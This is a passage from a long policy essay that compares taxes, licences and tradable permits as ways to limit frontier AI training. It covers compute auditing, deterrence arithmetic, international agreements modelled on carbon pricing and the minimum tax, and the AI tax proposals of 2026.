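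The company would then convert the compute used on its different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs, using both AI and human reviewers. Any job that improves capabilities would count as capability research, even if it also helps safety. In one example, capability research takes 66 percent of the company's compute. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies its outside auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects not classified as capability research, chosen at random, weighted by compute.

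That sample is a better check than it may look. If 10 percent of the supposedly harmless compute is really capability research, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects comes from it is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent.

If only 2 percent is mislabelled, the chance of sampling any of it is 45 percent for one report but 97 percent over six reports (about three months). Even then, a reader can notice the problem only if the project description is honest enough to reveal it.

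Dean and Larsen want false reports to have legal consequences. Developers would first make the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial statements or under a regulation with stronger penalties. Directors who could be liable for a false report would have a reason to check on their staff.

Even so, Dean and Larsen judge the basic version "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would put companies under heavy pressure to cheat. They worry especially about work done on outside compute and about capability research under another name. Either could happen without an outright lie, since employees with a target to meet may label their work too generously. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even under this pressure. That figure is an estimate for a system that nobody seems to have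 built, and they admit that they aren't very confident in any given detail of their proposal.

### What a 6 percent error costs

Suppose a developer has one million chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second on taxable work, and hides 6 percent of them. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the hidden 60,000 chips perform

60,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If a developer hides 6 percent of its computation, a government that charges a tax of $10 per 10¹⁸ FLOP loses $1.9 billion and still collects about $29 billion, or 94 percent of what it is owed. With a licence threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer can use the hidden computation to complete a run almost twice the size that needs permission, even if the rest of its records are accurate.

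The auditor would need an error below 3.2 percent to rule out a hidden 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP in this fleet, or below 0.8 percent if the run could last a year. The error would have to be ten times smaller for a fleet ten times larger, and more efficient algorithms would make smaller hidden runs a concern too.

A tax on a narrower activity can lose much more than 6 percent of its revenue. Dean and Larsen discuss a cap of 15 percent on the share of compute used for capability research. If a company declares 15 percent and hides another 6 percent of its fleet, its true share is 21 percent. A tax on research compute would then lose 6/21, or 29 percent, of its revenue.

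Tax evasion can also endanger the public. If the developer would have paid the tax and trained anyway, evasion only moves money from the treasury to the developer. But if the full tax would have made the run unprofitable, evasion lets a run go ahead that the tax should have prevented, and the public faces the same danger as from an unlicensed run.

A licensing agency only has to find large runs, while a tax authority must measure every liable unit, including millions of small jobs. This advantage partly makes up for the licence's need for accuracy. Much of a 6 percent error might come from rough conversions between chips or wrong guesses about idle machines, and a developer can't use such errors to train a frontier model. Training one takes tens of thousands of chips working together for months. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 60,000 chips draw 84 megawatts, about as much as a small city, which a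 power company or a satellite could notice. New methods that let distant data centres train one model together would weaken the licence's advantage. A tax that exempts small runs would share it, though the authority would still have to measure the runs it found.

A regulator that looks only for large runs also leaves smaller experiments unregulated. Lifland warns that developers would then accumulate better methods while they waited for permission to train, and that capabilities could jump once the regulator approved a run. To prevent this, a licensing agency would need records nearly as complete as a tax authority's.

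### Making the penalty exceed the gain

A developer that cares only about money will obey if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

The penalty here means everything the developer loses if it is caught, including any tax it has to repay. For the hidden chips in the example, the gain from tax evasion is the unpaid $1.9 billion. The gain from an unlicensed run could be the whole lead over the developer's rivals, and with it the customers, investors and researchers that a better model attracts, as Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Suppose the lead is worth $100 billion, like the prize in the earlier contest. The penalty would then have to exceed:

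| Chance of detection | To deter $1.9 billion of tax evasion | To deter an unlicensed run worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.8 billion | $200 billion |
| 20% | $9.5 billion | $500 billion |
| 5% | $38 billion | $2 trillion |

Present penalties are far below most of these amounts. The American civil penalty for tax fraud is 75 percent of the unpaid tax. A company that is caught must also pay the tax itself, so it loses 1.75 times what it tried to save (ignoring interest). This deters a profit-maximizing company only if the chance of detection is above 57 percent. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace its maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

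Fines, like liability, can't take more than the company is worth. With a 20 percent chance of detection, seizing all of a $500 billion developer would barely deter a gain of $100 billion. In practice the state would get less. Anthropic has committed at least $542 billion to future computing capacity, so its suppliers might be claiming the same assets. Fines are also least effective against the company most tempted to cheat, which is the one about to lose the race and go bankrupt anyway.

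### When fines run out

Taking the model away removes the gain itself. A developer that is caught then gets nothing from the run, so the other penalties have to satisfy

chance of detection × penalty > chance of escape × gain.

For the $100 billion lead, the penalty needed to deter evasion is $400 billion if the chance of detection is 20 percent, but $25 billion if it is 80 percent. Seizure is therefore most useful with good monitoring. It also has to happen early, because confiscating the original achieves little if a copy survives.

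A shutdown order can stop a run before there is a model to copy. The FRONTIER Act, whose emergency power is of this kind, would leave enforcement to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, fears that if the under secretary isn't interested in enforcement, nobody else will be able to enforce the law, because the bill would permanently override the states' own rules. (He had not yet read the whole bill when he wrote this.)

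Criminal liability reaches people whom the company's bankruptcy would otherwise protect. An executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. It also makes secrets harder to keep, since employees who might be prosecuted have a reason to talk first. If 200 people know about an illegal run and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

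Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers would raise that 1 percent and may be the cheapest way to improve detection. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protections and "kill switches" could win very large majorities in Congress. Tax evasion may need fewer accomplices, because a handful of managers can decide how to label a research project.

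The government can also cut off a company's supply of new chips. Frontier developers need so many that losing a year's deliveries could cost them more than any likely fine. The threat also works against foreign companies that a domestic court can't reach. Under the November export rule, existing foreign data centres that fail to get a licence within 90 days face such restrictions. But the threat might not deter a developer that expects to win the race with the chips it already has.

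All these penalties depend on a government's willingness to use them. *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* complains of "zero consequences for three million chips" and calls for an export-control case like that of BNP Paribas, the French bank that pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking American sanctions and paid almost $9 billion. That case made other banks much more careful. A government may be reluctant to do the same to a leading AI company that its economy or armed forces rely on. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the November rule, and reports that President Trump pressed Nvidia's board a week later to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had stepped down amid a scandal over chip diversion. A tax authority can set a penalty in proportion to the amount evaded, but a licensing agency whose only effective penalty is to close the company may hesitate to use it for a modest violation.

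### Tax authorities and safety regulators

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a budget of about $12 billion a year. It had roughly 100,000 employees at the start of 2025 but lost about a quarter of them within months. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions $10 million for CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models. At $3 per chip-hour, that would rent the 60,000 hidden chips for 55 hours. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier complained in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that only people with access to computing can do the research needed to hold the labs to account.

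Despite its size, the IRS would still need engineers with the right expertise, and the private auditors who might help are struggling too. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for the US government to build up its own expertise and speed up work on verification now, arguing that both would be worth having even if the worst risks never appear.

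The two kinds of agency also have different powers. The IRS can demand a company's records, obtain others from its bank, and seize property for unpaid tax without first winning a lawsuit. It normally has three years to reassess a tax return and no time limit in cases of fraud. These powers suit a tax, because the authority can still collect the money if it discovers an undeclared run two years late. A safety regulator may by then be too late to prevent harm from a dangerous run, so it needs inspectors on site and the power to stop work at once, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has for reactors. No American agency has equivalent powers over AI training.

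Faivre and Cen list the relative independence of tax administration among its advantages. American law forbids the president to order or stop the audit of a particular taxpayer, which would give an AI company some protection from a hostile president and make it harder for a friendly one to spare it an audit. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve fixed terms, but President Trump dismissed one in 2025. A licensing agency is more exposed to political pressure than a tax office because it makes fewer, larger decisions that depend more on judgement.

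Under either instrument, tax auditors could compare a company's chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud invoices with the chips it declared, while safety inspectors checked how the chips were used. American tax returns are confidential by law, so Congress would have to let the IRS share what it found.

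## Getting states to agree and to stay in

A government has little power over data centres in other countries, even if it enforces its rule fully at home. If the rule drives training abroad, the danger moves abroad too. This leakage affects both licences and taxes, and preventing it requires an agreement between states.

### What one country can do alone

A developer that owed $10 billion in tax on the 10²⁷ FLOP run, which costs $2.1 billion, could pay three times the normal price for computing abroad and still save $5.8 billion. If a regulator had instead refused the run a licence, a developer that expected a $30 billion profit from it would have an even stronger reason to move. A law can apply to the company rather than to the place where the chips are, so that an American developer owes the tax wherever it trains, but the developer might then move its headquarters too.

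Few places outside the United States have enough chips and power for a frontier training run, and the American government controls chip exports, so developers would be slow to move their training abroad to avoid an American rule. They would move faster to avoid a British or French one, because they could train in the United States.

The US government worries more about being overtaken. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an American lead of about seven months, taken from an estimate by Emberson. In Gan's scenario, American labs delayed by a year finish in month 30, while a Chinese lab that starts seven months behind and doesn't slow down finishes in month 25.

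The two estimates are close, but it's less clear how much such a lead matters. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence, so a six-month lead may or may not be enough to get there first. The lead could also last longer if Chinese companies slowed down too, as Lifland and colleagues expect. A comparison of published models leaves out any models that each side uses only internally.

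### One price instead of a quota for each country

Forty years after his paper on prices and quantities, Weitzman (2014) made a different argument for prices in *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help*. He proposed that countries negotiate a single minimum price on carbon and each keep the revenue. Under quotas, every country bargains for a generous quota for itself, but under a common price it must weigh its wish for a low rate on its own industry against its wish for a high rate on everyone else's.

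A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose ten similar countries train AI, and each suffers $1 billion of harm from every unit of training anywhere in the world. A cut of r units costs each country r²/2 billion dollars, as it did Lab A in the earlier example. A country that negotiates only its own quota wants to cut 1 unit, because any further cut costs it more than the $1 billion per unit it saves itself. If all ten cut 1 unit, each gains

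10 × 1 − 1²/2 = $9.5 billion.

Under a common tax of $p billion per unit, every country cuts p units and gains

10p − p²/2.

Each country gains the most, $50 billion, when p is 10. So an entirely selfish country would vote for a tax of $10 billion per unit, which equals the harm that one unit does to all ten countries together.

A majority vote can set the wrong tax when countries expect different amounts of harm. Suppose six of the ten countries expect only $0.2 billion of harm per unit and the other four expect $2.2 billion. The total is still $10 billion. Each country prefers a tax of ten times its own harm, so six want $2 billion and four want $22 billion. A majority vote would produce $2 billion, a fifth of the right rate. Weitzman's voting result depends on the median estimate of the harm being close to the average, and estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of ten or more.

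Keeping the revenue at home also makes compensation cheaper. At the $10 billion rate, each country gives up training worth $50 billion, so its partners would need to pay it at most that much. Under tradable permits, a country that used to train 100 units and received permits for 50 would cut 10 units and buy 40 permits from abroad for $400 billion. In *Internalizing the Climate Externality*, Weitzman doubts that voters would tolerate such payments and fears that corrupt rulers would steal permits and sell them.

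Other economists reached similar conclusions. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*, argue that a common price lets each country promise "I will if you will", which is hard to do when every country has a different target. Cooper, Cramton and colleagues, in *Global Carbon Pricing*, would let each country choose how to charge for carbon, such as through a tax or a permit market, as long as its charges added up to the agreed price.

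Weitzman's main evidence against quotas is the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which gave rich countries individual targets averaging 5 percent below their 1990 emissions. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and developing countries had no binding targets. Weitzman concedes that his case for a single price is "more of a plausible conjecture than a rigorous theorem".

The conjecture is less plausible for AI than for carbon. Nearly every country emits carbon, but the United States and China do most of the frontier training, so the choice is between one price and roughly two quotas. A ceiling on the size of any training run is also a single number. Each side would want a low ceiling for its rival but would have to accept the same ceiling itself, and Weitzman found the same counterweight in a common price. A ceiling would be harder for the United States to accept, though, because it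 would let China catch up, and Scher and colleagues admit that their own agreement gives up the American lead.

### A tax that the treasury pays back

A state could tax its developer $50 and then give it a $50 training subsidy. The developer would have paid the agreed rate, and a foreign auditor could verify the receipt, but training would cost the same as before.

States in a race would have a strong motive to secretly refund the tax to their own labs. Suppose the simple contest is between two labs in different countries, with a prize of $100 billion, compute at $1 billion per unit and an agreed tax of $9 billion per unit. Each lab buys 2.5 units and has an even chance of winning. If one government secretly refunds the tax, its lab buys 8.3 units, the other lab buys 0.8, and the first lab's chance of winning rises to 91 percent. If both governments refund the tax, each lab buys 25 units,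 the same as with no agreement.

A treaty could forbid governments from refunding the tax to developers, but it would also have to cover cheap electricity, free land, soft loans and overpriced defence contracts, any of which could be legitimate. Letting governments keep the revenue makes the treaty attractive to sign, but it also gives them the money to offset the tax. If the revenue went to an international fund, governments would have to pay for refunds from other revenue, but fewer would join.

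A state laboratory doesn't need a subsidy to offset the tax, because the tax it pays goes to the government that owns it. The tax might still restrain a laboratory with a fixed budget, but the same government sets that budget and can raise it. Military projects would be similar.

A limit on chips or training runs is harder to undo with subsidies. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is ten times larger than a ceiling of 10²⁶, however much money a government gives its developer. Foreign inspectors would still have the problems with counting chips and checking workloads described in the last section, but they wouldn't also have to trace subsidies through a national budget. A state could hide a run, but that would clearly break the agreement, whereas a state that supports its AI industry can argue for years about what the support was for.

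Licensing has this advantage only if it includes the ceiling. If each state issues its own licences, a regulator friendly to developers can approve every application, which would undo the agreement as completely as refunding the tax would.

### How much does one outsider matter?

If countries with 80 percent of the world's carbon emissions cut theirs in half, the total falls by 40 percent, as long as the other countries don't emit more in response. An incomplete climate agreement is therefore still useful in proportion to the emissions it covers.

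For AI, the value of an incomplete agreement depends on how dangerous each project is. Suppose there are five projects, each with an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 41 percent, and stopping four of the projects reduces it to 10 percent. But if each project has a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping four reduces the overall chance only from 99.999 percent to 90 percent.

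Scher and colleagues fear something like the second case, so they want a halt to cover every country. They think a deal between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would fail once the next closest country caught up, probably within a couple of years. Even on this view, partial participation would probably give safety researchers about two more years to work, which is roughly as much time as Amodei hopes for.

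Some experts, including LeCun, reject the premise that a single project could be enough. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", expect it to spread slowly enough for society to build defences, and would rather strengthen those than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. If they are right, an AI agreement could tolerate outsiders about as well as a climate agreement does, though there would be less reason to have one. Finke, who takes a middle position, assumes that some states with weaker AI industries stay outside, but thinks an agreement is still worth signing if members can leave when an outsider catches up.

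### Rewards and penalties

Advanced chips are the most obvious reward for membership, because a few allied countries control their supply. Trager and colleagues suggest that members could sell chips only to one another. Scher and colleagues would also offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would impose sanctions and visa bans on countries that refused. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a good precedent for restricting trade this way. It barred its members from trading ozone-destroying chemicals with outsiders, and every country eventually joined. But industry soon had affordable substitutes for those chemicals, and there is no obvious substitute for a frontier model.

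The threat to withhold chips works best on countries that can't make their own. It is weaker against China, which makes some chips and is already denied many of the best foreign ones by American export controls. The United States could offer to relax those controls if China signed. But chips last for years, so if China later left the agreement, it would have more of them than before.

The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a "climate club", whose members would adopt a common carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A uniform tariff is simpler than a border charge based on the carbon in each product. It also suits AI better, because a foreign model can reach its users over the internet without passing through customs. Suppose a country outside the club sells its members $1 trillion of goods a year. A 5 percent tariff would cost that country at most $50 billion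 a year, which should persuade it to join if it has no serious AI project, but probably not if it expects to gain $100 billion, or military superiority, from AI within two years.

Weitzman mentions a version that uses existing trade law. If the agreed carbon charge counts as a normal cost of doing business, then exempting a company from it is a subsidy, and other countries may impose duties in response under World Trade Organization rules. The same reasoning could apply to a refunded training tax, if somebody could prove the refund.

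Finke describes a more direct safeguard, in which the signatories jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt training by withholding them. Nobody has built this, so he assumes that members would comply mostly to protect their reputations, which is a weak incentive for a great power that thinks it is about to win.

### The minimum tax and the shipping charge

The 15 percent global minimum tax on large companies, negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives countries a reason to stay in. If a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, the country of its parent company can collect the remaining $10 million. If the parent's country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. A country with a low rate therefore loses revenue to others without becoming more attractive to companies.

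A training tax could copy this. If a run owed $10 billion and the developer's own government collected only $2 billion, the countries where the developer sold its services could collect the other $8 billion between them. They could treat a refund as unpaid tax too. The developer's government would then have good reason to collect the full amount itself. (This wouldn't reach a state laboratory, or a company that gives its models away.)

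However, the United States refused to let other countries collect the missing tax on American profits. Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* reports that President Trump withdrew from the project in January 2025 and that Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on countries that had adopted the rule. The G7 gave way in June. According to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*, 147 countries and jurisdictions agreed on 5 January 2026 to a package that exempts American-headed groups from these top-up taxes, though they must still pay any minimum tax that a country levies on profits earned within its borders.

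The minimum tax also has problems with refunds and disguised exemptions. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* explains that some incentives, including certain American research credits, may no longer lead to a top-up tax. A similar concession in a training tax would let governments return the money as research support. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026) describes the latest changes, made in September. Members will review one another's laws, and a tax that a country charges only to companies already liable for a top-up tax elsewhere will generally not count towards the minimum. Guidance on related benefits was still to come.

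Negotiators at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, have had less success with a charge on shipping emissions. In April 2025 they approved a "net-zero framework" for ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce more than 85 percent of the industry's emissions. Ships that missed targets for cleaner fuel would have had to buy "remedial units", and the money would have gone to a fund to help developing countries. According to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked the framework's formal adoption that October, and the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against its supporters.

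In early December 2026 the framework failed again, even though the EU, China and Brazil supported it. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the meeting approved a weaker text as the basis for more talks in April. The new text leaves the targets open and delays the measures until 2029 at the earliest. Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026) notes that the original is technically still under consideration but is unlikely to be adopted.

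The new text also contains an "invest compliance option", under which a shipping company that missed its target could invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief points out that the company could profit from missing its target, because the investment might earn a return. This is another form of the offsetting subsidy, but here it is part of the agreement itself.

Shipping is also poor evidence that a single price is simple to negotiate. Small island states originally asked for a flat levy. By 2025 the proposal had become two sets of targets, several payment rules and a fund, and countries could argue about each. But Kyoto's quotas did no better. In both tax cases the United States was powerful enough to win an exemption or a delay, and it would be at least as hard to overrule on AI.

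### When to lift the limits

States may be more willing to accept limits if they know how the limits will end. Finke looked for a model in arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none of the main ones defines success. They mostly set a fixed term or a procedure for dissatisfied members to leave. The 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, for instance, lasted 15 years, and either side could withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests.

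Finke considers several conditions for raising a ceiling on training compute. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could prepare for it by accumulating chips, and the danger might not have passed by then. A long period without AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, since the limits would have kept the most dangerous models from being built. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could also cause an accident. A council of experts could judge the danger more directly, but governments might not accept its answer.

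He therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. These would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A member could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The notice period is meant for cases where an outsider suddenly obtains enough chips to compete.

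This plan postpones the hardest question, which is reasonable when nobody can answer it yet. But if an extension requires everyone's agreement, any member can end the limits by refusing. Finke also accepts that models will keep improving under a fixed ceiling as developers find more efficient methods. The new organisation might therefore need the power to lower the ceiling as well as propose conditions for raising it.

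Finke doesn't discuss a tax. The tax rate could fall gradually as evidence of safety accumulated, so the limits wouldn't end on a single day, though a ceiling can also rise in steps.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments are a long way from any of this. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry described it as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and that both sides agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

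In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had established a dialogue on AI, through which either country could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government has announced a limit on training or a common tax.

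Even the incident channel requires new domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He suggested starting with cases where an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. McGuire thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

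Testing is the topic in the dialogue most relevant to a licence or a tax. If American and Chinese officials came to trust the same tests, they could use them to decide which models were too dangerous to train further, a standard that a common licence would need. For a tax, they would have to agree on how likely a catastrophe was and how much it would cost, which is a harder subject for two rivals to start with.

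## Revenue, permit auctions and the value of scarce licences

Most politicians who proposed AI taxes in 2026 wanted to raise revenue. A government could instead tax training to reduce it, but above a certain rate, raising the tax further would reduce revenue as well as training.

### The rate that raises the most

Suppose developers would together train 100 units a year without a tax, where a unit is again 10²⁶ FLOP, and give up 10 units for every $1 billion of tax per unit. At a tax of $t billion they train 100 − 10t units, so the government collects

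t × (100 − 10t) billion dollars.

| Tax per unit | Training | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 80 units | $160 billion |
| $5 billion | 50 units | $250 billion |
| $8 billion | 20 units | $160 billion |
| $10 billion | None | Nothing |

Revenue peaks at $250 billion, when the tax halves the amount of training developers do. A government that wants no more than 20 units of training has to charge $8 billion per unit, which raises $160 billion, $90 billion less than the peak. A tax of $2 billion per unit raises the same $160 billion with four times as much training, so a finance minister who considered only revenue would have no reason to prefer either rate.

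A bad forecast makes the conflict worse. If demand turns out twice as high at every price, the $8 billion tax leads to 40 units of training, double the target, and raises $320 billion, double the expected revenue. Raising the tax to $9 billion would bring training back to 20 units but reduce revenue by $140 billion.

All this assumes that developers cut training steadily as the price rises. The three labs in the earlier contest behave differently, because they spend a total of $66.7 billion, including tax, whatever the rate. A tax of $9 billion per unit raises $60 billion from them and a tax of $99 billion raises $66 billion, although they train 90 percent less at the higher rate. Raising the tax on such a race would never reduce revenue. Real developers would run out of investors at some rate, but nobody knows what it is.

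### Who gets the value of a scarce licence

The government could instead issue permits for 20 units and auction them at a single price. Developers want 20 units when each costs them an extra $8 billion, so the auction also raises $160 billion. If the government gives the permits away, the amount of training is the same, but the holders keep the $160 billion as scarcity rent. New York limited the number of its taxi licences for decades, and by 2014 a licence sold for about $1 million.

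Free permits can leave a developer better off than no regulation would. Suppose the 100 units came from five identical developers, each of which trained 20. Each developer's first unit was worth $10 billion more than it cost, and this surplus fell evenly to zero by the last unit, so each developer gained $100 billion. If one developer then receives all 20 permits free, it keeps 4, on which it gains $36 billion, and sells the other 16 for $128 billion, for a total of $164 billion. Each of the other four developers buys 4 permits for $32 billion and gains only $4 billion. Compared with no regulation, the developer that received the permits is $64 billion better off, while each of its rivals is $96 billion worse off.

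If the holder is not allowed to sell its permits, it keeps training 20 units while its rivals stop. It earns nothing from permit sales, but it can charge its customers more because it is the only firm still training frontier models.

Governments usually give free permits to companies that already do the regulated activity. *AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, describes the simplest method, grandfathering, which gives each company permits for a fixed fraction of its past use. If the fraction is 0.2, a developer that used 40 units in training gets 8 permits and a newcomer gets none. Grandfathering would also lead AI developers that saw the rule coming to train more beforehand to raise their share, so the government would have to base the shares on a period before anyone expected the rule.

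A newcomer can at least bid in an auction, but an established company may outbid it just to keep it out of the market. Suppose the established company would earn $100 billion without a rival, and each company would earn $40 billion if they competed. The newcomer would pay up to $40 billion for the permits it needs. The established company would pay up to $60 billion to keep it out, and might not use the permits. Governments have met this problem when auctioning radio spectrum. In 2000 Britain reserved one of its five third-generation mobile licences for a new entrant, and the auction still raised £22.5 billion. A training auction could similarly limit how many permits one developer may hold.

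Free permits are also worth lobbying for. If five equally persuasive companies competed for $160 billion of permits as the labs compete in the contest, they would spend four-fifths of that value, or $128 billion, on trying to win. In practice they would spend far less, since all federal lobbying in the United States costs only about $5 billion a year. But even a small fraction of the $128 billion could distort the decisions of an agency with a few hundred staff. An auction removes the incentive to lobby for free permits, though companies would still lobby over the number of permits and, as under a tax, over the definition of training.

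The rent is politically useful in one respect, since it gives companies that hold valuable permits a reason to defend the cap. But they will also oppose issuing permits to anyone else, and they may stop defending the cap if their permits lose value. The price of a New York taxi licence collapsed after Uber began carrying passengers without one. Training permits would lose their value in the same way if a new method produced frontier capabilities from runs too small to need a permit.

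### What a training tax could raise today

The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Doubling that estimate for the full year gives about $12 billion, which would bring the two companies' total for 2026 to about $44 billion.

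The following amounts are arithmetic on that total, before any change in behaviour:

| Tax on research compute | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | $0.44 billion |
| 10 percent | $4.4 billion |
| 100 percent | $44 billion |
| $10 per 10¹⁸ FLOP (about 500 percent) | $220 billion |

The tax could not raise the last amount, because the companies could not pay it. OpenAI expected revenue of $36 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, and Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. If both companies behaved like the labs in the contest and kept their total spending at $44 billion, that tax would cut their research compute by five-sixths and raise about $37 billion.

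The $44 billion excludes Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer. OpenAI's part of it dates from February and may be too low, because The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. The amount is growing. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports that OpenAI's entire research and development bill for 2025 was $19.2 billion.

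Even so, a training tax could not replace the revenue that governments may lose to automation. RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment and Mitigate Federal Revenue Impacts* (2026) cites estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of working hours over ten to 15 years, and puts labour's share of federal revenue at about two-thirds. The federal government collects roughly $5 trillion a year. If it lost a tenth of what it collects from labour, the gap would be

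0.1 × ⅔ × $5 trillion ≈ $330 billion a year,

or more than seven times what the two companies spend on research compute. The economist Anton Korinek, in UDN's *課徵算力稅 美國主流議題*, a Taiwanese news report, expects that a tax on all AI computing would raise a little money but have no major effect at today's level of spending.

### The proposals of 2026

Gordon and Patel complain that the debate turned to which tax to use before lawmakers had settled what they were trying to do. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation, along with general tax reforms, without recommending one over the rest. He wants AI companies to pay more towards public services and data centres to bear the costs they impose on their neighbours. He also sees taxes as a check on concentrated power.

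None of Ramzanali's 34 headings is a tax on training runs. Some would still raise the cost of training, such as a tax on computer equipment, cloud computing or data. Others would hardly affect it, such as an increase in corporate income tax when a developer has no profits. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax for that reason. He also reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Congress could therefore raise more by trimming those tax breaks than by doubling the price of research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic.

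Senator Wyden's draft bill would tax the gross receipts of data-centre services and deny data centres the research credit and immediate write-offs for equipment (bonus depreciation), according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). The draft leaves the rate open, but the Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* describes it as in the low single digits. A 3 percent tax on $44 billion of research compute would raise $1.3 billion and add 3 cents to each dollar spent on training, too little to change anyone's plans for a frontier model. The Cato Institute, which opposes the bill, warns that even a rate this low, combined with other taxes, could take more than all of a data centre's profits in some parts of the country. That would discourage building data centres for training and for serving customers equally.

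Senator Warner's narrower proposal to end the write-offs for AI data centres would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, or about $3 billion a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax the energy that data centres use, with larger ones paying more, to help families with their electricity bills (Jacobs, *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*). This tax too would fall on both training models and serving customers.

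Korinek and Lockwood's Brookings proposal would tax final services and, for now, leave training untaxed. They add that it may eventually become desirable to tax the resources that very advanced AI systems accumulate for themselves.

Senator Sanders wants by far the most money. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take half the shares of every AI company with yearly receipts of at least $200 million, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*. Sanders claims that the fund could hold $7 trillion, and would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. Among 340 million Americans that is

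0.05 × $7 trillion ÷ 340 million ≈ $1,030

a year each, and not a month as Reason's headline has it. The fund would be worth less than $7 trillion if the bill reduced the price of the shares, which Reason thinks likely.

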